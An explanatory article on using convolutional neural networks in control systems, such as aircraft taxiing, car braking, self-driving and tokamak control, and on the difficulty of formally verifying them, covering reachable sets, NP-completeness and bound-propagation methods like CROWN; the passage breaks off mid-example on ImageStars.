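# Convolutional neural networks in control systems and the difficulty of proving them safe

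## What does a convolutional network do in a control loop?

A control system measures what a machine is doing and uses the measurement to adjust the machine. A thermostat measures temperature and switches a heater, and cruise control measures speed and adjusts the throttle. Each measurement is a single number, and an engineer can write a rule that turns it into a command. A camera delivers tens of thousands of numbers at a time, none of which means much alone, and a rule that turns them into a steering angle is very hard to write. A convolutional neural network (CNN), a function whose many adjustable numbers a computer fits to example images, can be used instead. Lane-keeping assistants and adaptive cruise control in modern cars use neural networks in this way, according to the survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025).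 Researchers have also used such networks, mostly in a flight simulator, to steer an aircraft along a runway.

### The loop

Engineers call the machine under control the plant. Its state is a few numbers that describe it at any moment. For a car in a lane, these are the distance from the middle of the lane and the angle at which the car points. A sensor measures something related to the state, a controller computes a command from the measurement, and the command changes the state, which changes the next measurement. This cycle is called feedback, and the plant, sensor and controller together form a closed loop. Driving with closed eyes would be open-loop, because no measurement would correct the steering when wind or a slope pushed the car off course.

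With a camera as the sensor, one turn of the loop fits into a single equation. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) give it in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*; with one letter changed, it reads:

    next state = f(state, C(P(state, environment)))

The equation is evaluated from the inside out. The camera, P, produces an image from the plant's state and surroundings. The controller, C, which includes the network, produces a command from the image. The plant's law of motion, f, gives the next state from the current state and the command.

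"Environment" covers everything that affects the image but is not part of the state, such as clouds, the time of day, puddles and skid marks. For an aircraft on a runway, it also includes the distance already travelled, which is usually left out of the state but determines whether the image shows a dash of the painted centre line or the gap between two dashes.

Engineers know some of these three functions better than others. The law of motion often fits in two lines. The controller may be enormous, but all its weights are stored in a file. No formula describes the camera, and Cai and his co-authors observe that nobody can define mathematically the exact set of images that show a car five metres ahead.

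### Inside the network

A CNN is a chain of simple operations, or layers. The layer that gives the network its name slides a small grid of weights, a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products, plus a constant. Take three rows of five pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright, and a filter of three by three:

    pixels          filter
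    0 0 1 1 0      -1 0 1
    0 0 1 1 0      -1 0 1
    0 0 1 1 0      -1 0 1

The pixels show a bright vertical stripe, two pixels wide. The filter fits in three places. In the first, its left column lies on three dark pixels and its right column on three bright ones, so the sum is 3 (the constant is zero here). One pixel to the right, the sum is 3 again. In the last place, the left column lies on the stripe and the right column on dark pixels, so the sum is -3. The filter gives a large positive number where dark turns to bright and a large negative number where bright turns to dark.

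Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them in small steps, over thousands of images with known answers, to reduce the error of the final output. Convolution uses the same nine weights across an image of any size, whereas a layer that connects every pixel of a 100 by 100 image to a single output needs 10,000 weights for that output alone. Needing fewer weights is one reason engineers prefer convolution for images.

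After the filter comes a function that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, the ReLU (short for rectified linear unit). It turns 3, 3, -3 into 3, 3, 0. The step looks trivial, but without something like it a deep network would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. Many CNNs then apply pooling, which keeps the largest number, or the average, of each small neighbourhood and so shrinks the grid. Moving the filter several pixels at a time has a similar effect. The last layers are usually dense: each of their outputs is a weighted sum of all the inputs. (A convolutional layer is itself a dense layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat, so methods for dense layers apply to it too.)

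*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a small network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position and heading from a colour image of 200 by 360 pixels. Preprocessing crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to grey, divides it into 128 boxes and replaces each box with the average of its 16 brightest pixels. It then shifts all the values so that their mean is 0.5, which makes the result less dependent on the light. The resulting image is 8 pixels high and 16 wide. The network applies eight filters of 8 by 8 pixels to the left and right halves of this image, which gives 16 numbers. Two dense layers with eight outputs each follow, and a final layer outputs the position and heading. The network has 32 ReLUs and fewer than 750 weights and constants. Its designers kept it small so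 that a verification tool could analyse it quickly.

Cai and colleagues use a larger convolutional network for braking. It passes a 32 by 32 greyscale image through four convolutional layers with 3 by 3 filters. The first layer has 16 filters and the last has 128, and each layer halves the height and width of the grid. Including the dense layers that follow, the network has about 8,400 ReLUs. It is still very small compared with networks used in road vehicles, which may have millions or billions of parameters, according to Mitra and colleagues.

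### Estimating the state or computing the action

The taxi network estimates the state, and a separate formula computes the steering. Such a network is called a perception network, and the formula is an ordinary control law that engineers could have written for any other position sensor. TaxiNet, which a team at Boeing gave to a team at Berkeley for the study *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), has the same layout. It estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading error from an image of the runway taken from under the right wing, and a handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

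An end-to-end controller drops the middle step and learns "a mapping from raw sensor data to control" (Everett's 2021 tutorial, *Neural Network Verification in Control*).

A perception network and an end-to-end controller can differ by only a few weights. The taxi network's last layer and its control law are both weighted sums, so Julian and colleagues could fold the law into that layer. The resulting network maps an image straight to a rudder command, and the aircraft moves exactly as it did before. With a perception network, an engineer can compare an estimate of 4.2 metres with a true position of 5 metres and find an error of 0.8 metres. An end-to-end controller produces no such estimate, so the engineer can judge its output only against what another driver would have done, or by where the machine ends up.

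The braking controller lies somewhere between. Its convolutional part estimates the distance to the obstacle. That estimate and the measured speed then enter further dense layers, also trained, which output a braking command between 0 and 1. There is an estimate to check, but no simple law behind it. (Since the speed does not come from the image, P in the loop equation has to stand for the camera and the speedometer together.)

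### A taxiing aircraft and a braking car

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, rolling down a runway of Grant County International Airport at a constant 5 metres per second. Its state has two parts: p, the distance from the centre line in metres, and θ, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe the motion and the steering as follows:

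    p ← p + v Δt sin θ
    θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ
    φ = -0.74 p̂ - 0.44 θ̂

Here v is the speed, L = 5 metres is the distance between the front and back wheels, and φ is the steering angle. The hats mark the network's estimates of position and heading, which the steering law uses in place of the true values. The steering law takes position in metres and heading in degrees and gives the steering angle in degrees, while the second line gives the change of heading in radians. In the version that Cai and colleagues analyse, the time step Δt is 0.05 seconds but the controller runs only once a second, so each steering angle is held for twenty steps. The runway extends 10 metres to either side of the centre line.

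The taxi test in *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox that checks networks by sampling, begins 5 metres off the centre line with a heading error of 10 degrees. If the estimates were perfect, the steering angle would be -3.7 - 4.4 = -8.1 degrees. Over the next second the heading error would fall to about 1.8 degrees, but the aircraft would roll further out, to about 5.5 metres. It would not begin to come back until the following second.

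The car approaches a stationary vehicle. Its state is the distance d to that vehicle and its own speed v:

    d ← d - v Δt
    v ← v - a(u) Δt

The deceleration a(u) grows with the braking command u, which the network computes from the image and the speed. The car has to stop before d reaches zero, but no network can guarantee this from every starting speed and distance. If full braking gave 6 metres per second squared, a car at 20 metres per second would need about 33 metres to stop, so it would hit an obstacle 30 metres away whatever the command.

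### What counts as safe

A safety constraint is a condition on the state that must hold at every moment. It is usually written as a set of unsafe states. For the aircraft, these are all states with p above 10 or below -10, at any heading. For the car, they are all states in which the distance has reached zero but the speed has not. In the course reader *Principles of Safe Autonomy*, Mitra (2026) summarizes the idea as "something bad never happens".

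A proof that the loop never enters an unsafe state may cover only its first T steps, or it may cover all time. The weaker proof is enough for the braking car if T is long enough for the car to stop, since it can't hit anything after that. It is not enough for a vehicle that has to keep its lane for hours. Some studies instead consider the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, which suits conditions where lighting and sensor noise vary at random.

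Stability is a different property from safety, and neither implies the other. A closed loop is stable around a desired state, such as rolling straight along the centre line, if it stays near that state whenever it starts close enough to it. Control engineers usually want it to return to that state as well. Suppose the aircraft starts 9.5 metres from the centre line, pointing 20 degrees outward, and the steering law receives perfect estimates. It steers back hard and would return to the centre line if it had unlimited room, but one second later it is about 10.6 metres out and off the runway. Conversely, an aircraft that weaves for ever between 3 metres left and 3 metres right of the centre line stays within the safety constraint even though it never settles.

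Katz and her co-authors therefore analyse staying on the runway and approaching its centre as separate properties. *SAVER* tested the second. With random noise added to the pixels, the aircraft did not reach the required 90 per cent probability of being within 1 metre of the centre line after 100 metres of taxiing. This is poor tracking, but it does not mean the aircraft came close to the runway's edge.

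### Every state the loop can enter

Julian and colleagues ran their taxi controller 400 times from random starting points, under four kinds of cloud cover. Twenty seconds into each run, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centre line. This is good evidence that the controller usually works, but it can't prove that it always does, because 400 runs are a sample of infinitely many possible ones. Bad runs can be extremely rare. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan mention realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

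The alternative is to follow all runs at once. The reachable set is the set of all states the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states, in any environment the analysis allows. One computes it by applying the loop equation to the starting set, then to the resulting set, and so on. If a car starts 40 to 41 metres from an obstacle at exactly 10 metres per second and does not brake, its reachable distances after one second are 30 to 31 metres. The loop is safe for T steps exactly when none of the sets up to step T contains an unsafe state.

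To prove a loop safe for all time, we can look for an invariant, which is Mitra's term for a set that contains every reachable state. To prove that a set is an invariant, it is enough to check that it contains all the starting states and that no single step leads out of it. If the set also contains no unsafe state, the loop is safe. His example is a braking car with a perfect sensor. While the car brakes, its speed falls by a fixed amount a each time step, so from an initial speed v₀ (distance per time step) it brakes for at most v₀/a steps. It covers at most v₀ in each step, so it travels at most v₀²/a and cannot collide if it starts braking from farther away than that.

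The set has to be chosen carefully. For the aircraft, "within 10 metres of the centre line" fails the one-step check, because an aircraft at 9.9 metres that points outward leaves the set at once. Mitra solves the same problem in a lane-keeping example by also requiring the vehicle to point towards the centre or straight ahead. His proofs take only a few lines each because the controller receives the true position. If the controller relies on a camera and a CNN instead, the one-step check has to cover every image that could arise in every state of the set.

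Exact reachable sets can rarely be computed, so analysts compute an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. Suppose that a braking car will stop between 12 and 15 metres from the obstacle. An analysis that gives a range of 5 to 20 metres still proves that the car stops in time. If the analysis gives -2 to 25 metres, the car is just as safe, but the range includes a collision, and nobody can tell from the range alone whether the collision is real. According to Chen and Sankaranarayanan, the approach can prove that a system avoids unsafe states, but its standing weakness is that when the proof fails, it supplies no concrete run that reaches one.

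Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible states into 16,384 rectangular cells and used a learned image generator in place of the camera. For some cells, they could guarantee that an aircraft starting there stays on the runway, as long as the network sees only images the generator can produce. They labelled the remaining cells inconclusive rather than unsafe.

A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. Over-approximation is sound because the set it computes contains every reachable state, including any unsafe ones. A method that runs a thousand simulations and reports "safe" if none crashes is unsound. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unsure" is sound.

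A method is complete if, given enough time, it always settles the question one way or the other. For a traffic light that can only go from green to yellow to red and back to green, listing every state it can enter takes three steps, and the list answers any question about which states occur. That method is both sound and complete. (Usage varies: Cai and colleagues write "complete" of a method that misses no reachable state, which most authors would call sound.)

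Completeness can be impossible in principle for machines that move through continuous space. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli proved, as Chen and Sankaranarayanan recount, that no algorithm can decide reachability for every system with three or more state variables, even if each variable changes at a constant rate within each region of the state space. The problem is easier if the analysis covers only a fixed number of steps, or if the result can be "unsure" as well as yes or no, as in Everett's summary of tools for checking a single network.

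## Why do engineers choose convolutional networks for control?

Engineers choose convolutional networks mainly for machines that must act on images, because no short calculation turns an image into a state or a command. A control loop without a neural network is far easier to prove safe, and engineers still prefer that design where it works. They use other kinds of neural networks in control loops because these can replace calculations that are too slow to repeat many times a second.

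### What a camera offers

One camera can replace a lot of other equipment. At a drone race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organizers allowed each drone a single camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, and banned every external positioning system. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe the winning drone in *MonoRace* and argue that a drone that needs no motion-tracking system costs less and can fly in many more places.

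Engineers may choose a camera more for its convenience than its price. Wei, Forelli and colleagues (2023), in *Low latency optical-based mode tracking with machine learning deployed on FPGAs*, pointed a high-speed camera at the plasma in a tokamak, a machine that confines hot gas in a magnetic field. The camera views the plasma through one window, so technicians can adjust it at any time, whereas more magnetic sensors would have to go inside the vessel.

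The tokamak's older controller finds the plasma's main instability from 40 to 80 magnetic readings with a single matrix multiplication (a set of weighted sums). A camera image is harder to interpret and has between 1,024 and 8,192 pixels. Wei and his co-authors found that a CNN estimated the instability from these pixels more accurately than the conventional image-processing methods they tried. But they had trained the CNN to reproduce the magnetic sensors' values, so by this measure it could at best equal those sensors.

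The case for using learning in driving rests on the difficult situations. Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues (2019) write in *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* that classical methods handle most driving situations fairly simply but fail in the unusual ones. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) give an example in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* from a highway bridge near their New Jersey office. They suggest that handwritten rules could probably follow the road at one end of the bridge but would struggle 50 metres further on, where road crews have repeatedly patched the surface.

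A learned system can also fail when conditions differ from its training data. During a rainy spell, the same team tuned a car for a demonstration in Las Vegas, using training data from the course. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lane when the organizers changed the fences and banners around the course. The engineers retrained the network on the spot with new images, and the car then drove well throughout the event.

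### Few weights, used many times

Shared filters reduce the number of parameters most in the first layer, where the image is still big. Suppose this layer turns a grey image of 96 by 96 pixels into four feature maps (the grids of numbers that filters produce) of 48 by 48. Four filters of 4 by 4 pixels, which move two pixels at a time, can do this. Each filter has 16 weights and one constant, so the layer has 4 × 17 = 68 parameters. A dense layer with the same input and output would connect 9,216 pixels to 9,216 outputs and would need about 85 million parameters.

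A network with fewer parameters needs less memory and usually fewer training examples. A filter that has learned to respond to the edge of a road in one corner of the image also responds to it everywhere else, whereas a dense layer would have to learn it separately at each position.

Convolutional layers need few parameters, but the dense layers at the end of the network can need many. An early version of the tokamak network had 362,730 parameters, and fewer than 2,000 of them were in the convolutional layers, going by the layers' published sizes. That network was too large and slow for the chip inside the camera's image-capture card, so Wei and colleagues shrank the image to 32 by 32 pixels and narrowed the first dense layer from 256 outputs to 42, which left 12,910 parameters. They also stored each weight in 7 bits and set half of the weights to zero. The new system takes 17.6 microseconds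 from the camera's trigger to the finished control signal. The instability rotates about once every 100 microseconds, so a controller has time to react.

### ALVINN, DAVE and PilotNet

Neural networks steered vehicles before convolution became common. In 1989, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, which steered a vehicle on public roads. Its network was fully connected, had only 30 hidden units, and took a low-resolution image and coarse range-finder readings as input.

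In 2003 the US defence research agency DARPA began funding DAVE, a six-month project that used a convolutional network to drive a model car half a metre long with two cameras. The network learned from recordings of a person steering the car by remote control. In complex surroundings the car crashed about every 20 metres, and it tended to drive towards the sun when the sun was low.

Two members of the DAVE team joined the chip company NVIDIA in 2015 and began work on what became PilotNet. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) describes its first version, an end-to-end controller that computes a steering command from one camera image. Its nine layers are a normalization layer, five convolutional layers and three dense layers. The network has about 250,000 parameters but 27 million connections, so it uses each parameter about a hundred times per image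 on average.

The training data came from about 72 hours of human driving, during which three cameras filmed the road while a computer recorded the steering. Good driving contains few examples of recovering from a mistake, so a car trained only on good driving slowly drifts off the road. The engineers therefore added images that showed the road as if the car had shifted sideways or turned, and paired each with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

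They tested the network first in a simulator made from recorded video. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the middle of the lane, the simulator counted an intervention and put it back. The team assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds and defined autonomy as

    autonomy = (1 - 6 × interventions / elapsed seconds) × 100

If each intervention is counted as six seconds, a car that needs ten in ten minutes steers itself 90 per cent of the time. On a typical drive from the engineers' office to a nearby town, the car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns into other roads. That is about one intervention every five minutes. On a highway, it drove 10 miles without an intervention.

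In 1995, according to Grigorescu and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon's NAVLAB vehicle had already covered 6,000 kilometres, 98 per cent of them autonomously, so PilotNet's percentage alone does not show that convolution had improved driving. The stronger evidence for PilotNet is how little its engineers had to specify. They wrote no rules for finding lane markings, yet the car drove on marked, unmarked and unpaved roads.

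By 2020, PilotNet could steer on highways for an average of about 500 kilometres before a person had to take over, up from about 10 kilometres in its early days. This average excludes places where highways split or merge. The team tracked the progress in simulation, but one road trip of about 1,300 kilometres, from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, needed only one intervention on the highway. At 100 kilometres an hour, the average amounts to one takeover every five hours. That is impressive for a system with a single camera and no radar or maps, but far too frequent for a car without a driver. The retrospective presents PilotNet as a research system and suggests combining such a network with other components, including additional sensors and maps.

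### Training the whole task at once

The original argument for PilotNet's design was that end-to-end training improves every part of the network for the final result. Engineers who divide driving into lane detection, path planning and control have to choose a separate goal for each part, and they may improve lane detection in ways that don't improve the steering. Bojarski and colleagues expected an undivided network to be both better and smaller. As partial support, they showed that its early layers had learned to respond to the outline of an unpaved road, although steering commands were the only labels in the training data.

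PilotNet's later history supports this argument only in part. The steering angle was an awkward output because a car's path also depends on the vehicle, the road surface and the slope. Engineers also could not tell from a steering angle where the car would go next, and they found it hard to combine the angle with a separate system for detecting obstacles. The newer PilotNet therefore produces a trajectory, and a separate controller steers the car along it. The team also stopped training the network to copy the human driver's path. People now mark the edges of the lane in the recordings, and the network learns to follow the line halfway between them, a goal that engineers chose by hand.

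They made the second change after a puzzling failure in 2019. Successive versions of the network scored better in the simulator but were less steady on the road. The simulator created views from positions where the recording car had never been by warping the recorded image as if the world were flat, which bent lampposts and other upright objects. How much they bent depended on how far the simulated car had strayed from the recorded path. The network had learned to steer to remove this distortion, so it followed the human driver's path instead of the road. One clue was that networks trained only to keep their lane changed lanes perfectly wherever the human driver had.

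To measure the effect, the engineers drove the same highway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. In simulations based on the two recordings, a network that steers by the road should keep to the middle both times. Networks trained on human paths often shifted by more than half the distance between the driver's two paths, while those trained on lane centres shifted by less than 5 per cent of that distance. End-to-end training had optimized the whole task, but the task included a flaw in the images that nobody had noticed.

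The drone that won the Abu Dhabi drone race handles vision and control separately. A convolutional network called GateNet marks the pixels that belong to the racing gates, and conventional geometry converts the gates' corners into the drone's position. A filter combines this position with inertial readings, and a second network, which is not convolutional, converts the estimated state into motor commands. The drone flew two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds, reached 28 metres per second and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Bahnam and colleagues note that drones controlled end to end from images have not yet matched the best systems with separate parts. They still see end-to-end training as a possible improvement, because their control network does not account for errors in the estimated state.

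That assumption caused problems in their own flights. Simulation predicted lap times well but crashes poorly, because the simulator did not reproduce the errors in the vision-based estimates. The most reliable of their control networks completed 88.4 per cent of 43 flights.

### Replacing a slow calculation

A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, so in principle it can represent a control law too complicated for anyone to write down. This result guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. According to *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025), a trained network also needs much less computation than the optimization methods engineers would otherwise use, so it can run on small processors or at high frequency.

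The best known of those methods is model predictive control. At every step, a computer uses a model of the plant to predict what different sequences of commands would do, and chooses the one that best meets its objective within all the limits. It carries out the first command and then repeats the process. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, Monteiro, Bunijevac and colleagues developed such a controller for a plant that produces chilled water. The plant has so many interdependent inputs that it is hard to minimize energy use with simple feedback formulas and if-then rules. Most of the laboratory's industrial systems still run on classical control, however. Schofield (2025), in *Model Predictive Control for Industrial Control Systems at CERN*, says that the predictive method is not yet widespread there, although industry has used it for many years.

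Engineers at CERN are exploring neural networks as replacements for such controllers. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reviews several projects, including a network that imitates a cooling tower's predictive controller. That controller has no images to interpret, and the review does not describe the network as convolutional. The racing drone's second network also replaces a slow calculation. It has three layers of 64 neurons and computes motor commands 500 times a second on the drone's small flight processor, in a fraction of the time needed to plan and then track a path.

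*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a rival entry in the same championship that used separate modules for planning and control and reached 43 kilometres an hour in the main event. The winner's top speed was about 100 kilometres an hour. The two drones also estimated their position differently, so the difference in speed can't be attributed to the learned controller alone.

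A convolutional network at CERN works on a signal rather than an image. The Large Hadron Collider uses bent crystals to deflect stray particles into an absorber, and each crystal must sit at a precise angle. While a motor turns the crystal, two monitors record particle losses. When the angle is right, losses fall near the crystal and peak at the absorber. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) analyses a CNN whose filters slide along these recordings, so that it can recognize the pattern whenever it occurs. A human expert uses the network's output to pick out the promising range of angles, and a numerical method then finds the exact one, so the network does not close the control loop itself.

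### Where convolution is used now

Engineers still use convolutional networks in new control systems, usually to replace one component. *The eXtreme Wavefront Control Toolkit* (2026) describes an example from astronomy. Air turbulence blurs the image in a telescope, and a control loop corrects the blur by measuring the distorted light and reshaping a mirror many times a second. The usual software computes the correction as a weighted sum of the sensor's readings, but this sensor's readings are not proportional to the distortion, so a weighted sum loses sensitivity. Engineers instead used a convolutional network in the loop during real observations. They only had to redirect the data, and the rest of the control system was unchanged.

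The tokamak network has also moved from tracking to control. In 2023, Wei and colleagues had not yet connected it to the magnetic coils that act on the plasma. A later conference abstract, *Optical and machine learning based low latency plasma feedback control*, reports a working feedback system with a delay of 18.2 millionths of a second.

Attention layers are the main alternative to convolution. A convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image, whereas in an attention layer the influence of one part of an image on another depends on what the image contains. Attention is common in large image models, but the recent telescope, tokamak, drone and collimator systems all use convolution. Cai and colleagues built a second version of their braking controller that combines one attention layer with convolutional layers. It took ten to twenty times as long to verify, though its networks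 are also larger throughout.

### What a short formula offers

The steering law of the taxiing aircraft shows what engineers give up when they replace a formula with a network. If the estimates are perfect and the aircraft is near the centre line, its motion over one second reduces to two lines, with p in metres and θ in degrees:

    new p ≈  0.97 p + 0.07 θ
    new θ ≈ -0.74 p + 0.56 θ

A textbook calculation of the eigenvalues of these four coefficients shows that any small error eventually shrinks by about 23 per cent a second, so the aircraft settles on the centre line. An engineer can also check that if the sensor makes every estimate 20 per cent too large, the coefficients change a little and the aircraft's error still shrinks at almost the same rate.

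No fixed set of coefficients describes a network's errors, because a shadow or a skid mark may make the estimate 20 per cent too large in one image and too small in the next. If the network is used only for perception, the engineer keeps the steering law and has to worry only about the estimates, whereas an end-to-end controller also encodes the steering law in its weights.

Predictive control has no short formula either, but it keeps the plant within its limits by construction if its model is accurate. A network that imitates it learns to produce similar commands but does not check them against those limits. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2023), who studied the cooling-tower network in *Verification of Neural Networks Meets PLC Code*, report that control engineers still worry about the lack of safety guarantees.

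Bojarski and colleagues, the PilotNet team, conclude from their own experience and from developments in the field that handwritten rules are unlikely ever to drive as well as a network trained on large amounts of data. They accept giving up a detailed explanation of the network's behaviour in return. A smaller network is not necessarily easier to analyse. Detailleur and colleagues point out that deciding whether a closed loop is stable is already NP-hard in general when the network has a single neuron, so no known algorithm can settle every such case quickly as the systems grow.

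## How hard is it to bound what the network can output?

Considered apart from the camera and the aircraft, the network is a fixed function f that turns an image into a few numbers. To verify it, an engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and asks whether f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. An input in X whose output lies outside Y is a counterexample. One counterexample proves that the answer is no, and anyone can check it by running the network once. A proof that none exists has to cover all of X, which is far too large to try image by image. The taxi network's reduced image has only 128 pixels, but even if each pixel could take just two values, there would be 2¹²⁸ images, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

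Researchers usually choose a small neighbourhood of one image as X. A network is locally robust around an image x₀ if small changes to the pixels do not change its output much:

    if |xᵢ - x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then |f(x) - f(x₀)| ≤ δ

Here ε is the largest change allowed in any pixel, and δ is the largest change tolerated in the output. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 2/255 lets each pixel become lighter or darker by up to two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. For an image classifier, the correct class must instead keep the highest score. Local robustness is convenient because it needs only an image and one or two numbers. It does not establish whether a controller is safe, because a camera also produces images that are not close to any an engineer has checked.

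### Straight pieces

A ReLU follows one straight line for negative inputs and another for positive ones. Two of them are enough to show what makes verification difficult:

    y = ReLU(x + 1) - ReLU(x),   for x between -1 and 1

If x is negative, the second ReLU gives 0 and y = x + 1. If x is positive, both ReLUs pass their inputs unchanged and y = (x + 1) - x = 1. As x increases, y rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level, so its exact range is 0 to 1.

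Large ReLU networks also consist of straight pieces. A ReLU is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. As long as no ReLU switches between the two, the network's output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and its maximum is easy to find. Pooling that keeps the largest number adds similar switches. Bounding the output is hard because there can be so many pieces. With n ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive: 4.3 billion for the taxi network's 32 ReLUs, and a number with more than 2,500 digits for the braking network's 8,400. Many combinations never occur (in the example above, only two of the four occur between -1 and 1), but the number that do can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

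Convolution does not help here, because sharing filters reduces the number of weights but not the number of ReLUs. The four-filter layer has only 68 parameters, but it produces four maps of 48 by 48 numbers, and each of these 9,216 numbers passes through its own ReLU.

A ReLU causes difficulty only if its input can be both negative and positive within X. The edge filter described earlier gives the sums 3, 3 and -3. If every pixel can change by up to 0.1 but must stay between 0 and 1, the first two sums lie between 2.4 and 3 and the last between -3 and -2.4. The state of all three ReLUs is therefore fixed, and the layer is exactly linear on all of X. A sum can change sign only if the pixels can change by more than 0.5. In a deep network, though, small changes add up from layer to layer, and more and more ReLUs have inputs that could be either negative or positive.

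### Hard in the worst case

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Computers can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known algorithm always finds one quickly. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. The original proof had gaps in both halves, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*.

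One half of the proof has to show that a computer can check a solution quickly. The original argument was to guess a counterexample and run the network on it, but this did not rule out that the real numbers in a counterexample need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active. This turns the network into a weighted sum, and the search for a counterexample becomes a linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities that computers can solve in polynomial time. It also follows that if a counterexample exists, one exists with a manageable number of digits.

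The other half has to show that the problem is at least as hard as a known NP-complete one. The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle asks for a way to set variables to true or false so that every one of a list of conditions holds, where each condition has the form "at least one of these three is true". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a condition:

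    1 - ReLU(1 - x₁ - x₂ - x₃)

The result is 1 if at least one variable is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. But a network's inputs are real numbers, so three inputs of 1/3 also give 1, although none of them means "true". The network therefore needs an extra part that excludes fractions. The original version of this part accepted some false solutions, and Sälzer and Lange corrected it.

They also proved that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time by checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs.

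NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and many large problems are much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which verification tools attempt the same problems on hardware of equal cost. One set of problems consists of 100 networks made from random 3SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100, with a time limit of about 100 seconds per problem.

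### Carrying ranges through the layers

The cheapest way to bound a network's output is to carry a range, instead of a single number, through each layer. For the example with two ReLUs, this gives:

    x + 1 is between 0 and 2,   so ReLU(x + 1) is between 0 and 2
    x is between -1 and 1,      so ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1
    y is between 0 - 1 = -1 and 2 - 0 = 2

The result is sound but three times as wide as the true range. The output could reach 2 only if the first ReLU received x = 1 while the second received an x of zero or less. Interval bounds do not track that both ReLUs receive the same x. The same loss occurs throughout a CNN, because neighbouring filter positions share most of their pixels. After several layers, the ranges are often too wide to prove anything.

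Linear relaxation keeps the connection to x by enclosing each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the lowest possible upper line connects the two ends of the graph and has slope u/(u - l). The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, the first ReLU is never inactive, so it equals x + 1 exactly. For the second, l = -1 and u = 1, so

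    αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

and therefore

    (x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ 1 + (1 - α)x

For x between -1 and 1, this puts y between 0 and 2 - α. The bounds are 0 and 2 when α = 0, and exactly 0 and 1 when α = 1. Both pairs of bounds are sound, and they differ only because a different line was chosen.

The best known version of this method is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It works backwards from the output to the pixels. To find an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with its upper line if the ReLU's weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. The output is then at most a weighted sum of the numbers one layer further back. CROWN repeats this step until it reaches the image, then finds the sum's largest value by setting each pixel to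 whichever end of its range makes the sum larger. Since the lines depend on l and u, CROWN must first bound the inputs of every ReLU in the same way, layer by layer.

An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the upper and lower lines the same slope. In the example, that means α = 1/2 and an upper bound of 1.5. CROWN chooses the lower slope separately for each ReLU, and Zhang and colleagues found that this let them guarantee robustness over a neighbourhood up to 26 per cent larger. The calculation took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes automatically to make the final bound as tight as possible. Cruder bounds, which multiply together the largest magnification of each layer (its Lipschitz constant), can be very loose.

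Star sets are another way to keep track of what different values have in common. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, adapted them to images. An ImageStar consists of an anchor image, several generator images and a list of linear constraints. It contains every image that one can make by adding permitted amounts of the generators to the anchor. Their example is a grey image of 4 by 4 pixels in which one pixel can vary by 2 in either direction:

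    image = anchor + a × generator,   -2 ≤ a ≤ 2

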